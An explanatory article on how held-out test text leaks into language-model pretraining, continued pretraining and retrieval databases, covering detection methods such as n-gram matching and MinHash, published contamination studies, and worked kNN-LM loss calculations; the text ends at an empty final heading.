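# Data leakage between pretraining, continued pretraining and retrieval databases in held-out language-model evaluation

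## Held-out evaluation and the ways test text leaks

In language-model evaluation, data leakage means that a test text, or a near-copy of it, appears in data that the model trains on or searches. Much of the literature calls this contamination. Researchers evaluate language models on held-out text, which is set aside for testing, because a model can memorise its training text and still predict new text poorly. If the held-out text leaks, a good score may reflect memory or copying. Developers now train models on a large part of the public web and often take their held-out text from the same web, so leaks are easy to cause and hard to rule out. Some models also search a text database while they predict, and that database can contain the test text too.

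Developers consult a validation set repeatedly while choosing a model's settings and keep a separate test set for the final score. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, advise running a model on the test set once or a very few times, since repeated testing tunes the model to that set even if no test text enters the training data. If a test sentence does leak into the training corpus, the model assigns it what they call "an artificially high probability". Modern held-out sets are exposed to such leakage because of where their text comes from. The small validation set behind OLMo 3, an openly documented model, holds 18,523 documents, according to *Byte Language Models* (2026). They come from C4 (a cleaned web crawl), the Pile (a large mixed corpus), WikiText-103 (a set of Wikipedia articles) and similar sources, and other developers have trained models on C4 and the Pile.

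### Loss, perplexity and bits-per-byte

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these next-token probabilities:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Suppose a text runs "the ferry terminal will close on Friday", and the model, given the first six words, assigns "Friday" a probability of 0.05. The loss on that token is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0 nats (the nat is the unit that goes with the natural logarithm). At a probability of 0.99 the loss would be only 0.01. The loss on a held-out set is the average over all its N tokens, and perplexity is the exponential of that average:

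loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 3.0 nats per token is therefore a perplexity of about 20.1. On average, the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a uniform choice among 20 tokens.

Perplexity depends on how the tokenizer splits text into tokens. Bits-per-byte divides the same total loss, in bits, by the length of the text in bytes. A loss of 3.0 nats per token, divided by ln 2, is 4.33 bits per token. At four bytes per token, which *The Life of a Token* (2026) gives as the usual approximation for mostly English text, that is about 1.08 bits-per-byte. Recovering perplexity from bits-per-byte requires both the token count and the byte count, as *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) notes.

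*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that bits-per-byte depends on the tokenizer, although many researchers treat it as independent. Bits-per-byte is tokens per byte times loss per token. A larger vocabulary lowers the first and raises the second, and the two changes do not cancel. Schaeffer and Koyejo scored untrained models that spread probability evenly over all tokens, and a vocabulary of about 24,000 gave the best score on English web text. Two published tokenizers, both with a vocabulary of 200,000, differed by 0.88 bits-per-byte before any training. This dependence is a serious problem when comparing model families. It matters much less for a retrieval gain, the reduction in loss when a model retrieves compared with a stated model that does not, because the two models normally share a tokenizer.

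Since the loss is an average, a small leak can lower it substantially. If the model with a loss of 3.0 is tested on held-out text where 5% of the tokens lie in leaked passages, and its loss on those tokens drops to 0.1, the average falls to 2.855 and the perplexity falls from 20.1 to about 17.4, although the model predicts the other 95% no better than before.

### Three places where text is stored

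Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token over a large corpus. Continued pretraining is the same training continued on additional text. A retrieval database is a store of text that the model searches while predicting. Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023) used all three for one model in *InstructRetro*. They pretrained it on 1.1 trillion tokens, continued on another 100 billion, and let it search a database of 19 billion chunks of 64 tokens each. They kept a validation set out of all three.

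Text in the pretraining corpus influences a prediction through the model's weights. Training on a token adjusts the weights to make that token more probable in the same context. Only this effect on the weights remains at test time, and it may be strong for a passage that appeared hundreds of times in the corpus and undetectable for one that appeared once. Continued pretraining also changes the weights, but it happens later and often uses newer or more specialised text, so it can introduce an article published after the pretraining corpus was complete.

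A retrieval database can leak test text while the model is making predictions. RETRO, the model that Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, splits its input into chunks of 64 tokens. For each chunk, a search returns the most similar stored chunks, called neighbours, each with the 64 tokens that followed it in its original document. The model reads the neighbours and their continuations while it predicts the next chunk of the input. If the database holds a copy of the test document, a neighbour's continuation can be the exact text the model has to predict, so a leak here inflates the gain from retrieval in particular.

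Deleting a document from the database immediately ends its direct influence, but deleting it from a training corpus does not change a model already trained on it. The two stores are not completely separate, though, because RETRO also retrieves neighbours during training, so its training database has some influence on the weights. The database used at test time may be different and larger.

### One article and its copies

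Suppose a news agency writes a 600-word report on a ferry terminal closing, and forty newspapers publish it online. An evaluator puts one newspaper's page in a held-out set.

An exact copy of a held-out document can leak through simple bookkeeping errors. A crawler may have saved the page under two addresses, so removing one copy leaves the other in the pretraining corpus. A second team may download a fresh crawl for continued pretraining without checking the list of held-out pages. Or an engineer may index the entire corpus as a retrieval database, including the held-out part.

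Near-copies are harder to avoid because newspapers routinely make them. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) describes how wire bureaus edit agency stories and local papers cut them to fit. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports a pair of news items that differed only in the opening, where one had a place name and the other had the initials of the Associated Press. In a sample of 200,000 English news articles, *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) linked 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample covered only about 28% of its source corpus and left out many of the matching articles. Random splitting does not keep near-copies on the same side of the split. If the evaluator holds out 1% of pages at random, each held-out ferry page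 leaves on average more than 38 of its 39 siblings in the training data.

A long quotation copies test text into an otherwise new document. Suppose an essayist writes 3,000 words on coastal transport and quotes 150 words of the ferry report. The two documents as a whole are not duplicates, but wherever the quotation covers the chunk to be predicted, the essay is as useful as the original to a model that retrieves chunk by chunk. Any of these copies can end up in any of the three stores, and removing them from one store does not remove them from the others.

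### Leakage, overlap and reuse

If the retrieval database contains a reprint of the held-out ferry report, that is leakage, because the model searches data that includes the test text or a near copy of it.

Overlap is any wording that a held-out text shares with stored text, whether or not anyone copied it. The ferry report and thousands of other articles might all contain the sentence "the company did not immediately respond to a request for comment". A model that learns this phrase is learning something about how journalists write, which is what training is for. Overlap is evidence of leakage only when it is too long or too distinctive to arise by chance or convention, and even then someone has to check the match. When Metales and colleagues labelled 150 pairs that their detector had matched, 27 were false matches, all caused by shared boilerplate such as login pages, paywall notices and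 report templates.

Reuse is retrieval from text that the model was also trained on. Suppose the pretraining corpus and the database both contain a 2015 article about the terminal's opening, and the model retrieves it while predicting the 2026 report on the closure. This is reuse, but no test text has leaked. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies reuse by comparing databases built from a model's own training data with databases of documents new to it. The paper calls the new documents "held-out", which can be confusing because the term here means held out of pretraining, not set aside for testing. Reuse and leakage can occur together, as when a copy of the test article is in both the pretraining corpus and the database.

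### How researchers look for matches

Evaluators seldom know which text was copied from which, so they look for shared wording. The simplest tool is the n-gram, a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens. In decontamination, developers index the n-grams of the held-out text, search the training corpus for them and remove the documents that match. The pipeline in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, looks for shared 8-grams and gives rare ones more weight than common ones. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) instead measures the share of a test item's 50-character substrings that occur in the corpus. It classes the item as clean if that share is below 20% and dirty if it is at least 80%.

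The choice of n trades false positives against missed copies. Setting n to 5 flags stock phrases, while setting it to 13 misses a complete copy if one word in every thirteen has been changed. Studies use different values, and *Excess Separability* (2026) warns that this prevents direct comparison of two well-known contamination analyses, one of GPT-3 and one of C4. Some newer search tools tolerate small edits. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) allows substitutions, insertions and deletions, and lists 36 test items that look contaminated and that only this softer search flagged.

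Jaccard similarity compares two documents as wholes. It is the number of distinct n-grams they share divided by the number of distinct n-grams in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The sentences "The ferry terminal will close on Friday for repairs" and "The ferry terminal will close on Monday for repairs" each have eight pairs of consecutive words. They share six of these pairs and have ten different pairs between them, so their similarity is 0.6. With single words it would be 0.8, and with runs of five words only 0.25, because changing one word changes every n-gram that contains it. In a long document, a single change hardly affects the similarity, but a difference in length does. If a newspaper cuts the last 30% of the 600-word ferry report, the 5-gram similarity is about 0.70, below the 0.8 at which Borgeaud and colleagues removed training documents. The essay with its 150-word quotation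 scores about 0.04. For such cases, Broder's *On the resemblance and containment of documents* proposed a second measure, containment, which divides the number of shared n-grams by the number in one of the documents. A short test item that appears whole inside a long web page would have a containment of 1 in that page.

Computing Jaccard similarity for every pair in a corpus of millions of documents is too slow, but MinHash, which goes back to Broder's paper, estimates it quickly. A hash function turns each n-gram into a number, in effect putting all n-grams in a random order. The smallest number across two documents belongs to a shared n-gram with probability equal to their Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with new hash functions, or keeping the few hundred smallest numbers from each document, therefore gives an unbiased estimate from a short signature. Locality-sensitive hashing then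 groups the signatures so that only likely matches need comparing. In the version that Lee and colleagues used, a pair with similarity s becomes a candidate with probability 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰. This probability is 99% for a similarity of 0.8, 30% for 0.7 and under 2% for 0.6, so the method would usually miss the shortened ferry report.

The longest common substring is the longest unbroken run of tokens that appears in both texts, and it suits partial copies. Lee and colleagues removed repeated runs of 50 tokens or more, which would catch both the shortened report and the quotation. For each evaluation chunk, Borgeaud and colleagues fetched the ten nearest training neighbours, found the longest run in common and divided its length by that of the chunk, so that 0 means entirely new and 1 entirely seen. They regarded a run of about 8 tokens in 64 as low enough to rule out local leakage. The measure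 works poorly when edits are scattered. A chunk with every ninth token changed shares no run longer than 8 tokens with its source, even though the two are almost 90% identical. The measure also misses any copy that is not among the ten neighbours.

All these tools fail on paraphrase. Metales and colleagues made edited reprints of 200 articles by removing the agency credit, the first line and the last 30%, and their MinHash detector linked 92% of them to the originals. The detector compared only the first 2,000 characters, so many of the cuts at the end did not affect the comparison. They then had a language model rewrite the same articles with every fact, name and number intact. The detector linked none of the rewrites, and the median similarity fell from 0.81 to 0.04. It also linked none of the rewrites produced by two other models. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination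 Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, ran published decontamination filters on training examples that pose the same programming task as a test problem in different words. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. Their definition also includes more general versions of a task, so not every miss is a missed paraphrase, but that cannot explain such a low removal rate.

Translated text is even harder to catch by word matching, because a Finnish version of the ferry report would share little with the English one beyond names and figures. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a training corpus translated into 36 languages, warns that translated test items can pass simple overlap checks and still inflate scores. The Reflection Team (2026) accordingly calls its own MinHash filter a "practical but imperfect control" in the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

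The effect of a missed paraphrase depends on the test. Perplexity depends on the probability the model assigns to each exact token. A paraphrase contains the names, dates and figures but little of the original word order, so it should lower the loss much less than a reprint would. If the test question is when the terminal closes, the paraphrase helps the model as much as the original would.

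## Leakage through training data: C4, RealNews, Olmo 3 and Gaperon

A model without a retrieval database can use leaked text only through its weights. Its gain from that text is the baseline for judging leaks through a database. The gain varies greatly with the number of copies of the leaked text and the amount of other text in training. It also depends on the measure, because perplexity responds to very small changes in probability, whereas benchmark accuracy may not change until the shift in probability is large.

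### Duplicates in C4 and RealNews

C4 and RealNews, a corpus of news articles, each have a validation set drawn from the same crawl as the training set. In 2021, Lee and colleagues searched for near-duplicates across that split, using MinHash and then an edit-distance check. They found training-set matches for 4.6% of validation examples in C4 and 14.4% in RealNews. The developers of both corpora had already removed duplicates, but their methods could miss copies with small edits. For RealNews, they had compared only the first 100 characters of each article, so they would miss a copy with an agency credit added at the top. In C4, many of the matches were machine-generated pages, such as flight advertisements that differed only in cities and dates. One 61-word passage of wedding advice occurred 61,036 times in the training set and 61 times in the validation set.

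To measure the effect on perplexity, Lee and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on three versions of C4: the original, one without near-duplicate documents, and one without repeated runs of 50 tokens or more. When a text appeared in both the training and validation sets, they deleted only the training copy. The three models had similar perplexity on validation examples without duplicates, but on examples with duplicates, the model trained on the original C4 had much lower perplexity than the other two. Duplicated text being easier to predict cannot explain this gap, because all three models were evaluated on the same examples. On the full validation set, the three models again had similar perplexity, since only one example in 22 had a duplicate.

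Lee and colleagues also tested models that other teams had released. Transformer-XL was trained on LM1B, a benchmark of single news sentences, and two sizes of GROVER were trained on RealNews. The models' perplexities on the official validation sets were as follows.

| Model | Validation set | All examples | Examples with a near-duplicate in training | Examples without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
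| Transformer-XL | LM1B | 21.77 | 10.11 | 23.58 |
| GROVER-Base | RealNews | 15.44 | 13.77 | 15.73 |
| GROVER-XL | RealNews | 9.15 | 7.68 | 9.45 |

Without the duplicated examples, Transformer-XL's perplexity would be about 8% higher and GROVER-XL's about 3% higher. This comparison is weaker than the one on C4, because it lacks a model trained on clean data and some of the duplicated examples may be formulaic. Perplexity on duplicated examples was 12% lower than on unique ones for the smaller GROVER model and 19% lower for the larger. This is slight evidence of memorisation, because larger models tend to memorise more, and there would be no particular reason for the gap to widen with size if the duplicated examples were only easier.

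### One copy and many copies

Neither comparison isolates the effect of a single copy. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) isolated it in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* for OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter predecessor of OLMo 3. They made 7,814 pairs of documents, matched on source, length and difficulty, and repeated the model's midtraining with one document from each pair, chosen at random, inserted into the data. Midtraining is a late stage of 50 billion tokens that follows 4 trillion tokens of pretraining. The official midtraining run, which used the same data in the same order without the insertions, served as the control.

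When a document the model had not seen before was inserted once, its loss fell by 0.0221 nats per token more than that of its held-out partner. A reduction of that size would lower a perplexity of 20.1 to about 19.6. The effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, reaching 0.08 nats for four copies, 0.33 for 16 and 0.73 for 32. A reduction of 0.73 nats roughly halves perplexity.

Loss on arXiv papers that were never inserted also fell, by 0.042 nats, because the model had trained on many other arXiv papers. This drop was nearly twice the 0.023-nat reduction from inserting a paper itself. Without the held-out partners, a simple comparison of the two models would have counted ordinary learning about scientific papers as leakage.

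It can take many more leaked copies of a test set to raise benchmark accuracy than to lower loss. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems. They measured loss on the reference solutions and accuracy, the share of problems the models solved. A single copy brought the loss of almost every model below 3.594 nats, the limit their fitted curve predicts for clean training with unlimited computing power. Accuracy stayed near the baseline up to about 10 copies, then jumped at around 100. For the smallest model, 100 copies make up about a fifth of its training tokens.

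The 3.594 figure is extrapolated from five small models, so it deserves little weight. Part of the early drop in loss may also be the kind of domain effect that Banaei and colleagues separated out, since even one copy of the test set contains 5,000 solutions in the same format. The accuracy gains, however, clearly came from memorisation, because accuracy fell back to the baseline at every dose when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems but kept the numbers.

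Fewer copies can raise a model's score when it only has to choose among given answers. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks at random points in training and kept 10,000 similar questions out. A model with 774 million parameters, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter (the Chinchilla rule of thumb), correctly answered 49% of the held-out questions and 65% of those it had seen four times.

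More training data shrinks this advantage. For a model with 124 million parameters, questions seen 12 times had an advantage of 18 percentage points when the model was trained on twice the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens, and no measurable advantage at 15 times that number. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on a one-billion-parameter model trained on seven times the Chinchilla-optimal number. Four repeats raised accuracy by about one percentage point, and 144 repeats raised it by 19.

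### Decontaminating Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Pretraining uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining, a form of continued pretraining, adds 100 billion tokens selected to improve mathematics, code and question answering, and a last stage trains the models on longer documents. The team concentrated its decontamination on midtraining and on the last stage, which draws on the same data, because earlier studies suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end of training.

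Their tool, decon, works in two phases:

1. **Detection.** The tool takes n-grams from a training document at regular intervals and looks each one up in an index of n-grams from the benchmarks. Most lookups find nothing, which keeps this phase fast. A very common n-gram does not trigger the second phase by itself.
2. **Cluster expansion.** From a match, decon moves left and right through the document and records which benchmark items continue to match. It drops an item only after 11 misses, so a few changed words do not end the search.

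The tool then computes what share of the benchmark question's n-grams it found, giving rare n-grams more weight:

overlap = (sum of weights of the question's n-grams found in the training passage) / (sum of weights of all the question's n-grams)

Suppose a question has ten n-grams and the passage contains eight of them. With equal weights, the overlap is 0.8. If the two missing n-grams are rare and count three times as much as the others, the overlap falls to 8/14, or about 0.57. Weighting rare n-grams more heavily makes a match on stock phrases alone unlikely to reach the threshold.

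When an item has a question, an answer and a passage, overlap with the question normally counts for 70% of the score, the answer for 20% and the passage for 10%. The passage counts least because benchmark authors often take it from a public document, such as an encyclopedia article, which a training corpus may contain without containing any test question about it. The tool also requires a closer match for short items, and the team set the threshold after reading many matches by hand.

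Because of a preprocessing error, the first version failed to decontaminate against SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension benchmark. It also mishandled DROP, where a short question follows a long passage. The team fixed both problems by scoring the question, answer and passage separately. For multiple-choice tests, they matched the full text of the answers because the letters A to D caused false matches. Because decon requires every item to contain a question, it is not designed for the running text on which researchers measure perplexity.

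Much of the leaked material came from existing training collections such as Flan, whose authors had built examples by putting benchmark items into templates. Some collections contained complete validation or test sets. To see how much this mattered, Ettinger and colleagues compared two midtraining runs of 100 billion tokens, one with the leaked material and one without. These results concern benchmark scores:

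- On DROP, SQuAD and the mathematics benchmark Minerva, scores were substantially lower after decontamination.
- On a set of LeetCode programming problems, scores were close to zero in both runs.
- On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the entire benchmark had leaked, yet the model scored better without it.

For GSM8K, Ettinger and colleagues point to an explanation from the developers of Marin, another open model, that the leaked problems were in a different format from the test. The lower score on DROP is also hard to interpret, because the team removed every split of every benchmark, including more than 60,000 DROP training examples. The score may have fallen partly because the model was trained on fewer legitimate examples of the task, and the comparison cannot separate this effect from the loss of memorised test answers.

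### Gaperon's deliberate contamination

Inria, the French computing research institute, deliberately produced a more extreme case. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) trained French-English models of 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The late training data for one variant, Pepper, included the training sets of some benchmarks. Another variant, Garlic, started from an intermediate Pepper checkpoint and added the test sets. The Garlic stage lasted 100 billion tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model.

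The table gives accuracy in percent for the two variants, when the prompt contained five worked examples.

| Parameters | ARC-Challenge, Pepper | ARC-Challenge, Garlic | HellaSwag, Pepper | HellaSwag, Garlic | MMLU, Pepper | MMLU, Garlic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 38.8 | 39.1 | 51.8 | 53.5 | – | – |
| 8 billion | 54.9 | 59.2 | 72.7 | 74.5 | 52.0 | 64.9 |
| 24 billion | 55.9 | 70.9 | 75.6 | 88.3 | 52.2 | 79.8 |

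The smallest model gained almost nothing, and the largest gained 13 to 28 points. The scores are still surprisingly low for models trained on the test answers. In experiments with the 8-billion-parameter model, Godey and colleagues had to fill 16% of the last stage with test data, about 16 billion tokens, to match the average score of Qwen-2-7B, a strong open model of similar size. They raised the share as high as 75%, which meant hundreds of passes over the test data, but each increase improved the score less.

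Their explanation is that the ordinary text in the mix kept the model from fitting the test data completely. Format probably mattered too, since above 75% the model memorised the items so literally that its scores collapsed when the prompt's wording differed slightly from the training version. This resembles the GSM8K result in Olmo 3.

Training on test sets can improve a model's performance on related questions, so a rise in the leaked score overstates the role of memorisation. On CareQA, a healthcare benchmark left out of the training mix, accuracy rose from 39.4% for Pepper to 56.3% for Garlic with 16% test data. On ANLI, a logical inference test that was also left out, accuracy hardly changed. Contamination also lowered the ratings that another language model gave the 8-billion-parameter model's story continuations. Coherence, style and originality each fell by about half a point as the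 share of test data rose to 50%, while grammar stayed about the same.

Gaperon's developers introduced this exposure deliberately, but routine data selection can cause some by accident. Developers often use a neural classifier to select good web pages. Godey and colleagues found that such classifiers tend to give leaked benchmark items very high scores, so filtering can raise the share of test text in the corpus.

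### The causal effect of exposure in LeakScale

The comparisons for Olmo 3 and Gaperon do not separate the effect of memorised answers from that of general practice. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) designed an experiment in which practice could not help, using 2,048 new programming tasks in SQL and Python. Each task came with an arbitrary key and four possible values to insert into the program, and a private list determined which value was correct for each key. A model could not work out the correct value from the task, so without access to the list it could only guess, with a 25% chance of success.

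For each combination of model and programming language, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of additional weights. Singh trained one on the answers to half of the tasks and the other on the remaining answers. The training data contained each informative example 32 times. For every task, Singh compared the adapter trained on the answer with the one that was not, which controlled for differences in difficulty between tasks.

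Exposure raised Mistral 7B's accuracy by 3.2 points in SQL and 7.2 in Python, and Gemma 4 31B's by 10.7 points in SQL and 4.3 in Python. The gains were still 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh reworded the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points when Singh renamed the tables and fields.

Rewording removed the whole gain on MATH but not on LeakScale, probably because MATH required the models to reproduce a long solution, which the reworded question no longer prompted. LeakScale required them to recall only one value for a key, and the rewording kept the key. Rewording a benchmark is therefore not a reliable test for leakage of short facts.

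These results show that exposure caused the gain, but they are a poor guide to how much a web-scale leak would raise a score. Singh fine-tuned already trained models on concentrated answers, used a single adapter for each half, and held constant settings that affect the size of the gain, such as the sampling temperature. The outcome was again accuracy, so the experiment does not estimate the effect on perplexity.

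### Early and late exposure

The Olmo 3 team's decision rests on the claim that late exposure matters more than early exposure. Training gives some reason to expect this. AdamW, a common optimiser, shrinks all existing weights slightly at every step before adding the new update. By step t₂, the direct contribution of an update made at step t₁ has shrunk to the fraction

w = (1 − γλ)ᵗ²⁻ᵗ¹

where γ is the learning rate, here held constant, and λ is a setting called weight decay. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% remains after 100,000 steps. In the small model that Bordt and colleagues tested, the effect of leaked questions faded even faster than this. From the published settings of larger models, they estimated that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. An early update can still influence the later course of training, so these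 are rough estimates.

Direct tests on accuracy show the same fading. Bordt and colleagues inserted benchmark questions four times into the training data of a partly trained OLMo-7B, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. Fresh data mattered, because when they trained a small model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, part of the effect on its loss never faded.

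Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, compared the effects of early and late exposure to translation tests. They scored translations with BLEU, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches a reference translation. When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 100 copies of a German-English test early in training, its score immediately rose by about 70 points, but only about 40 points of that gain remained after another 100,000 steps. Late exposure caused a smaller initial jump but a higher final score. *Hubble* (2025), which studied memorisation of text deliberately inserted into training data, also reports weaker memorisation when the text was inserted only early in training.

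However, both studies that tested spreading copies evenly through training (Bordt and colleagues, and Kocyigit and colleagues) found that this produced the largest final gain, larger than late exposure did. The Olmo 3 report nevertheless cites Bordt and colleagues in support of concentrating on the end of training. Accidental leaks are also more likely to be spread out, because developers usually shuffle their data. Forty reprints of a ferry report, for example, would be scattered throughout pretraining.

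Documents seen late in training may have only a small advantage in perplexity over those seen early. Banaei and colleagues tracked the loss on inserted documents throughout the midtraining of OLMo 2 1B, during which the learning rate falls steadily to zero. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 steps had an initial effect of 0.084 nats per token, of which 21% survived to the end. Those inserted after step 20,000 had an initial effect of only 0.022 nats, but 82% survived. In both cases about 0.018 nats remained. The early documents had changed the weights more, but their effect had more time to fade. A different learning-rate schedule could change this result, and the experiment did not compare midtraining with the much longer pretraining stage before it.

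It still makes sense to clean the midtraining data first, because it contained complete test sets and little training followed. Whether the uncleaned pretraining data could also raise benchmark scores probably depends on model size. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 trained on about 42 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, far beyond the point at which a dozen copies of a test example stopped affecting scores in the small models of Bordt and colleagues. The 32-billion-parameter model trained on only about nine times the optimal amount, and larger models forget more slowly, so scattered copies are a more plausible problem there.

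## kNN-LM: how a stored copy lowers perplexity

In the OLMo 2 1B experiment, training once on a document lowered the loss on it by about 0.02 nats per token. A copy in a retrieval database can lower the loss on a single token by more than 1 nat, because the model looks the text up while it predicts. The effect is easiest to calculate for kNN-LM, one of the simplest retrieval models, which Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Generalization through Memorization*. kNN-LM adds a search to a trained language model without changing its weights.

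### Keys, values and the mixture

To build the database, which most kNN-LM papers call a datastore, the developers run the trained model once over a collection of text and save an entry for every token. Each entry's key is a vector of 1,024 numbers that the model computes from the text before the token, and similar contexts tend to have keys that lie close together. The entry's value is the token itself. The WikiText-103 training set has 103 million tokens, so its datastore has 103 million entries.

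At test time, kNN-LM predicts each token in four steps:

1. The model processes the text so far. This gives its ordinary probabilities for the next token, P_LM, and a vector for the current context.
2. A search finds the k stored keys closest to that vector. Khandelwal and colleagues set k to 1,024 and used the squared Euclidean distance, d.
3. Each neighbour receives the weight e^(−d). The probability P_kNN of a token is the total weight of the neighbours that have it as their value, divided by the weight of all neighbours. A token that no neighbour has as its value gets a probability of zero.
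4. A weighted average of the two probabilities gives the final prediction:

P' = λ·P_kNN + (1 − λ)·P_LM

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the neighbours contribute to the prediction. Khandelwal and colleagues tuned it on the validation set, and 0.25 worked best for WikiText-103.

Suppose the context is "the ferry terminal will close on" and the search returns three neighbours, two with the value "Friday" at distances 1 and 2 and one with the value "Monday" at distance 3. Their weights are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, so P_kNN is 0.91 for "Friday" and 0.09 for "Monday". Because the weights shrink exponentially with distance, a very close neighbour can outweigh all the others combined. If the datastore holds a copy of the ferry report, its key is almost identical to the current vector, and P_kNN for the next word of the report is close to 1.

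### The loss on one token

Suppose the model alone gives "Friday" a probability of 0.05, and a stored copy raises P_kNN to 1. With λ = 0.25, the mixture is

P' = 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.2875

and the loss falls from −ln 0.05 = 3.00 nats to −ln 0.2875 = 1.25 nats.

Khandelwal and colleagues give a real example of this. A passage about Anzac Day in a WikiText-103 test article on the Gallipoli campaign also appears, with a few words changed, in a training article. The next word is "honour". The model alone gave it a probability of 0.025, but with the near-copy in the datastore, P_kNN was 0.995. In another example, a test article mentions a singer's role in an opera by Bizet, and the next word is "Carmen". The neighbours came from unrelated articles that also mention Bizet's operas, so the datastore supplied a fact rather than a copy of the test text. The table compares these cases with the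 invented one and adds a token for which no neighbour has the right value.

| Next token | P_LM | P_kNN | P' | Loss without retrieval | Loss with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Friday", exact copy (invented) | 0.05 | 1 | 0.288 | 3.00 | 1.25 |
| "honour", near-copy | 0.025 | 0.995 | 0.268 | 3.69 | 1.32 |
| "Carmen", unrelated articles | 0.167 | 0.624 | 0.281 | 1.79 | 1.27 |
| "Friday", no useful neighbour (invented) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.038 | 3.00 | 3.28 |

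The near-copy saved 2.4 nats and the unrelated articles 0.5. These are hand-picked examples, so the difference between them is only an illustration.

Useless neighbours can raise the loss by at most −ln 0.75, or 0.29 nats per token, while good ones can lower it by several nats on a token to which the model gives low probability. The average can therefore improve even if most predictions get worse. According to *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023), retrieval improved predictions for only 42% of the tokens in the WikiText-103 test set, and large gains on a minority of tokens lowered overall perplexity. A small number of leaked passages could produce the same pattern.

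### Copying with and without a limit

The mixture caps the probability of the correct token at λ + (1 − λ)·P_LM, however many copies the datastore holds. In the ferry example the cap is 0.2875, so the loss cannot fall below 1.25 nats. Raising λ to 0.9 would lower that minimum to 0.10 nats, but it could add up to 2.3 nats to the loss on every token without a useful neighbour. A single λ for all tokens has to balance these two effects, and the best value on WikiText-103 was low.

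A model that takes in retrieved text through attention has no such limit. Attention lets a transformer use earlier or retrieved tokens when predicting the next one, and training can teach the model to copy through it. *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models* (Armeni, Honey and Linzen, 2022) measured this kind of copying by giving models a short story in which the same list of nouns appears twice, then comparing the loss on the second list with the loss on the first. For lists of ten unrelated nouns, GPT-2's loss on the second list was 2% of its loss on the first. The figure was 88% for a transformer of similar size trained only on WikiText-103, and 100% for one with random weights. Copying is therefore learned, and it improved greatly with more training data. It also depended on attention, because scrambling GPT-2's attention weights removed most of the effect.

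In *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking and Repeated Reading* (2024), the loss on a paragraph fell almost to zero when the model's context already contained that paragraph. RETRO also uses attention to read its retrieved neighbours. Its perplexity on the WikiText-103 test set fell as low as 3.92, which Borgeaud and colleagues attribute partly to text that their deduplication missed.

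### A test set with 5% leaked tokens

The effect on a whole test set depends on the share of leaked tokens and on how much each model gains from them. In an invented example, copies of 5% of the test tokens are in both the training data and the retrieval database. The ordinary model has learned a little from the training copies, and the retrieval model can copy from the database through attention.

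| | Loss on clean tokens (95%) | Loss on leaked tokens (5%) | Average loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without retrieval | 3.00 | 2.70 | 2.985 | 19.8 |
| With retrieval | 2.95 | 0.20 | 2.8125 | 16.7 |

Retrieval appears to reduce perplexity by 15.8%. On the clean tokens alone, perplexity falls from 20.1 to 19.1, a reduction of only 4.9%.

Testing both models on the same text does not cancel the leak, because the leak helps them by different amounts. It lowers the ordinary model's perplexity by 1.5% and the retrieval model's by 12.8%. If f is the share of leaked tokens, the measured gain in nats is

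measured gain = (1 − f) × gain on clean tokens + f × gain on leaked tokens

The measured gain here is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 2.50 = 0.1725 nats. The leaked tokens make up 5% of the test set but contribute 72% of the gain. With the same losses, a leak of about 2% would double the measured gain from 0.05 to 0.10 nats.

The limit in kNN-LM reduces this distortion but does not remove it. If the ordinary model gave every leaked token the same probability, a loss of 2.70 would correspond to a probability of 0.067. With perfect copies and λ = 0.25, the loss on those tokens would fall to 1.20, and the measured reduction in perplexity would be 11.5%, still more than twice the clean figure.

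### Why training leaves a weaker trace

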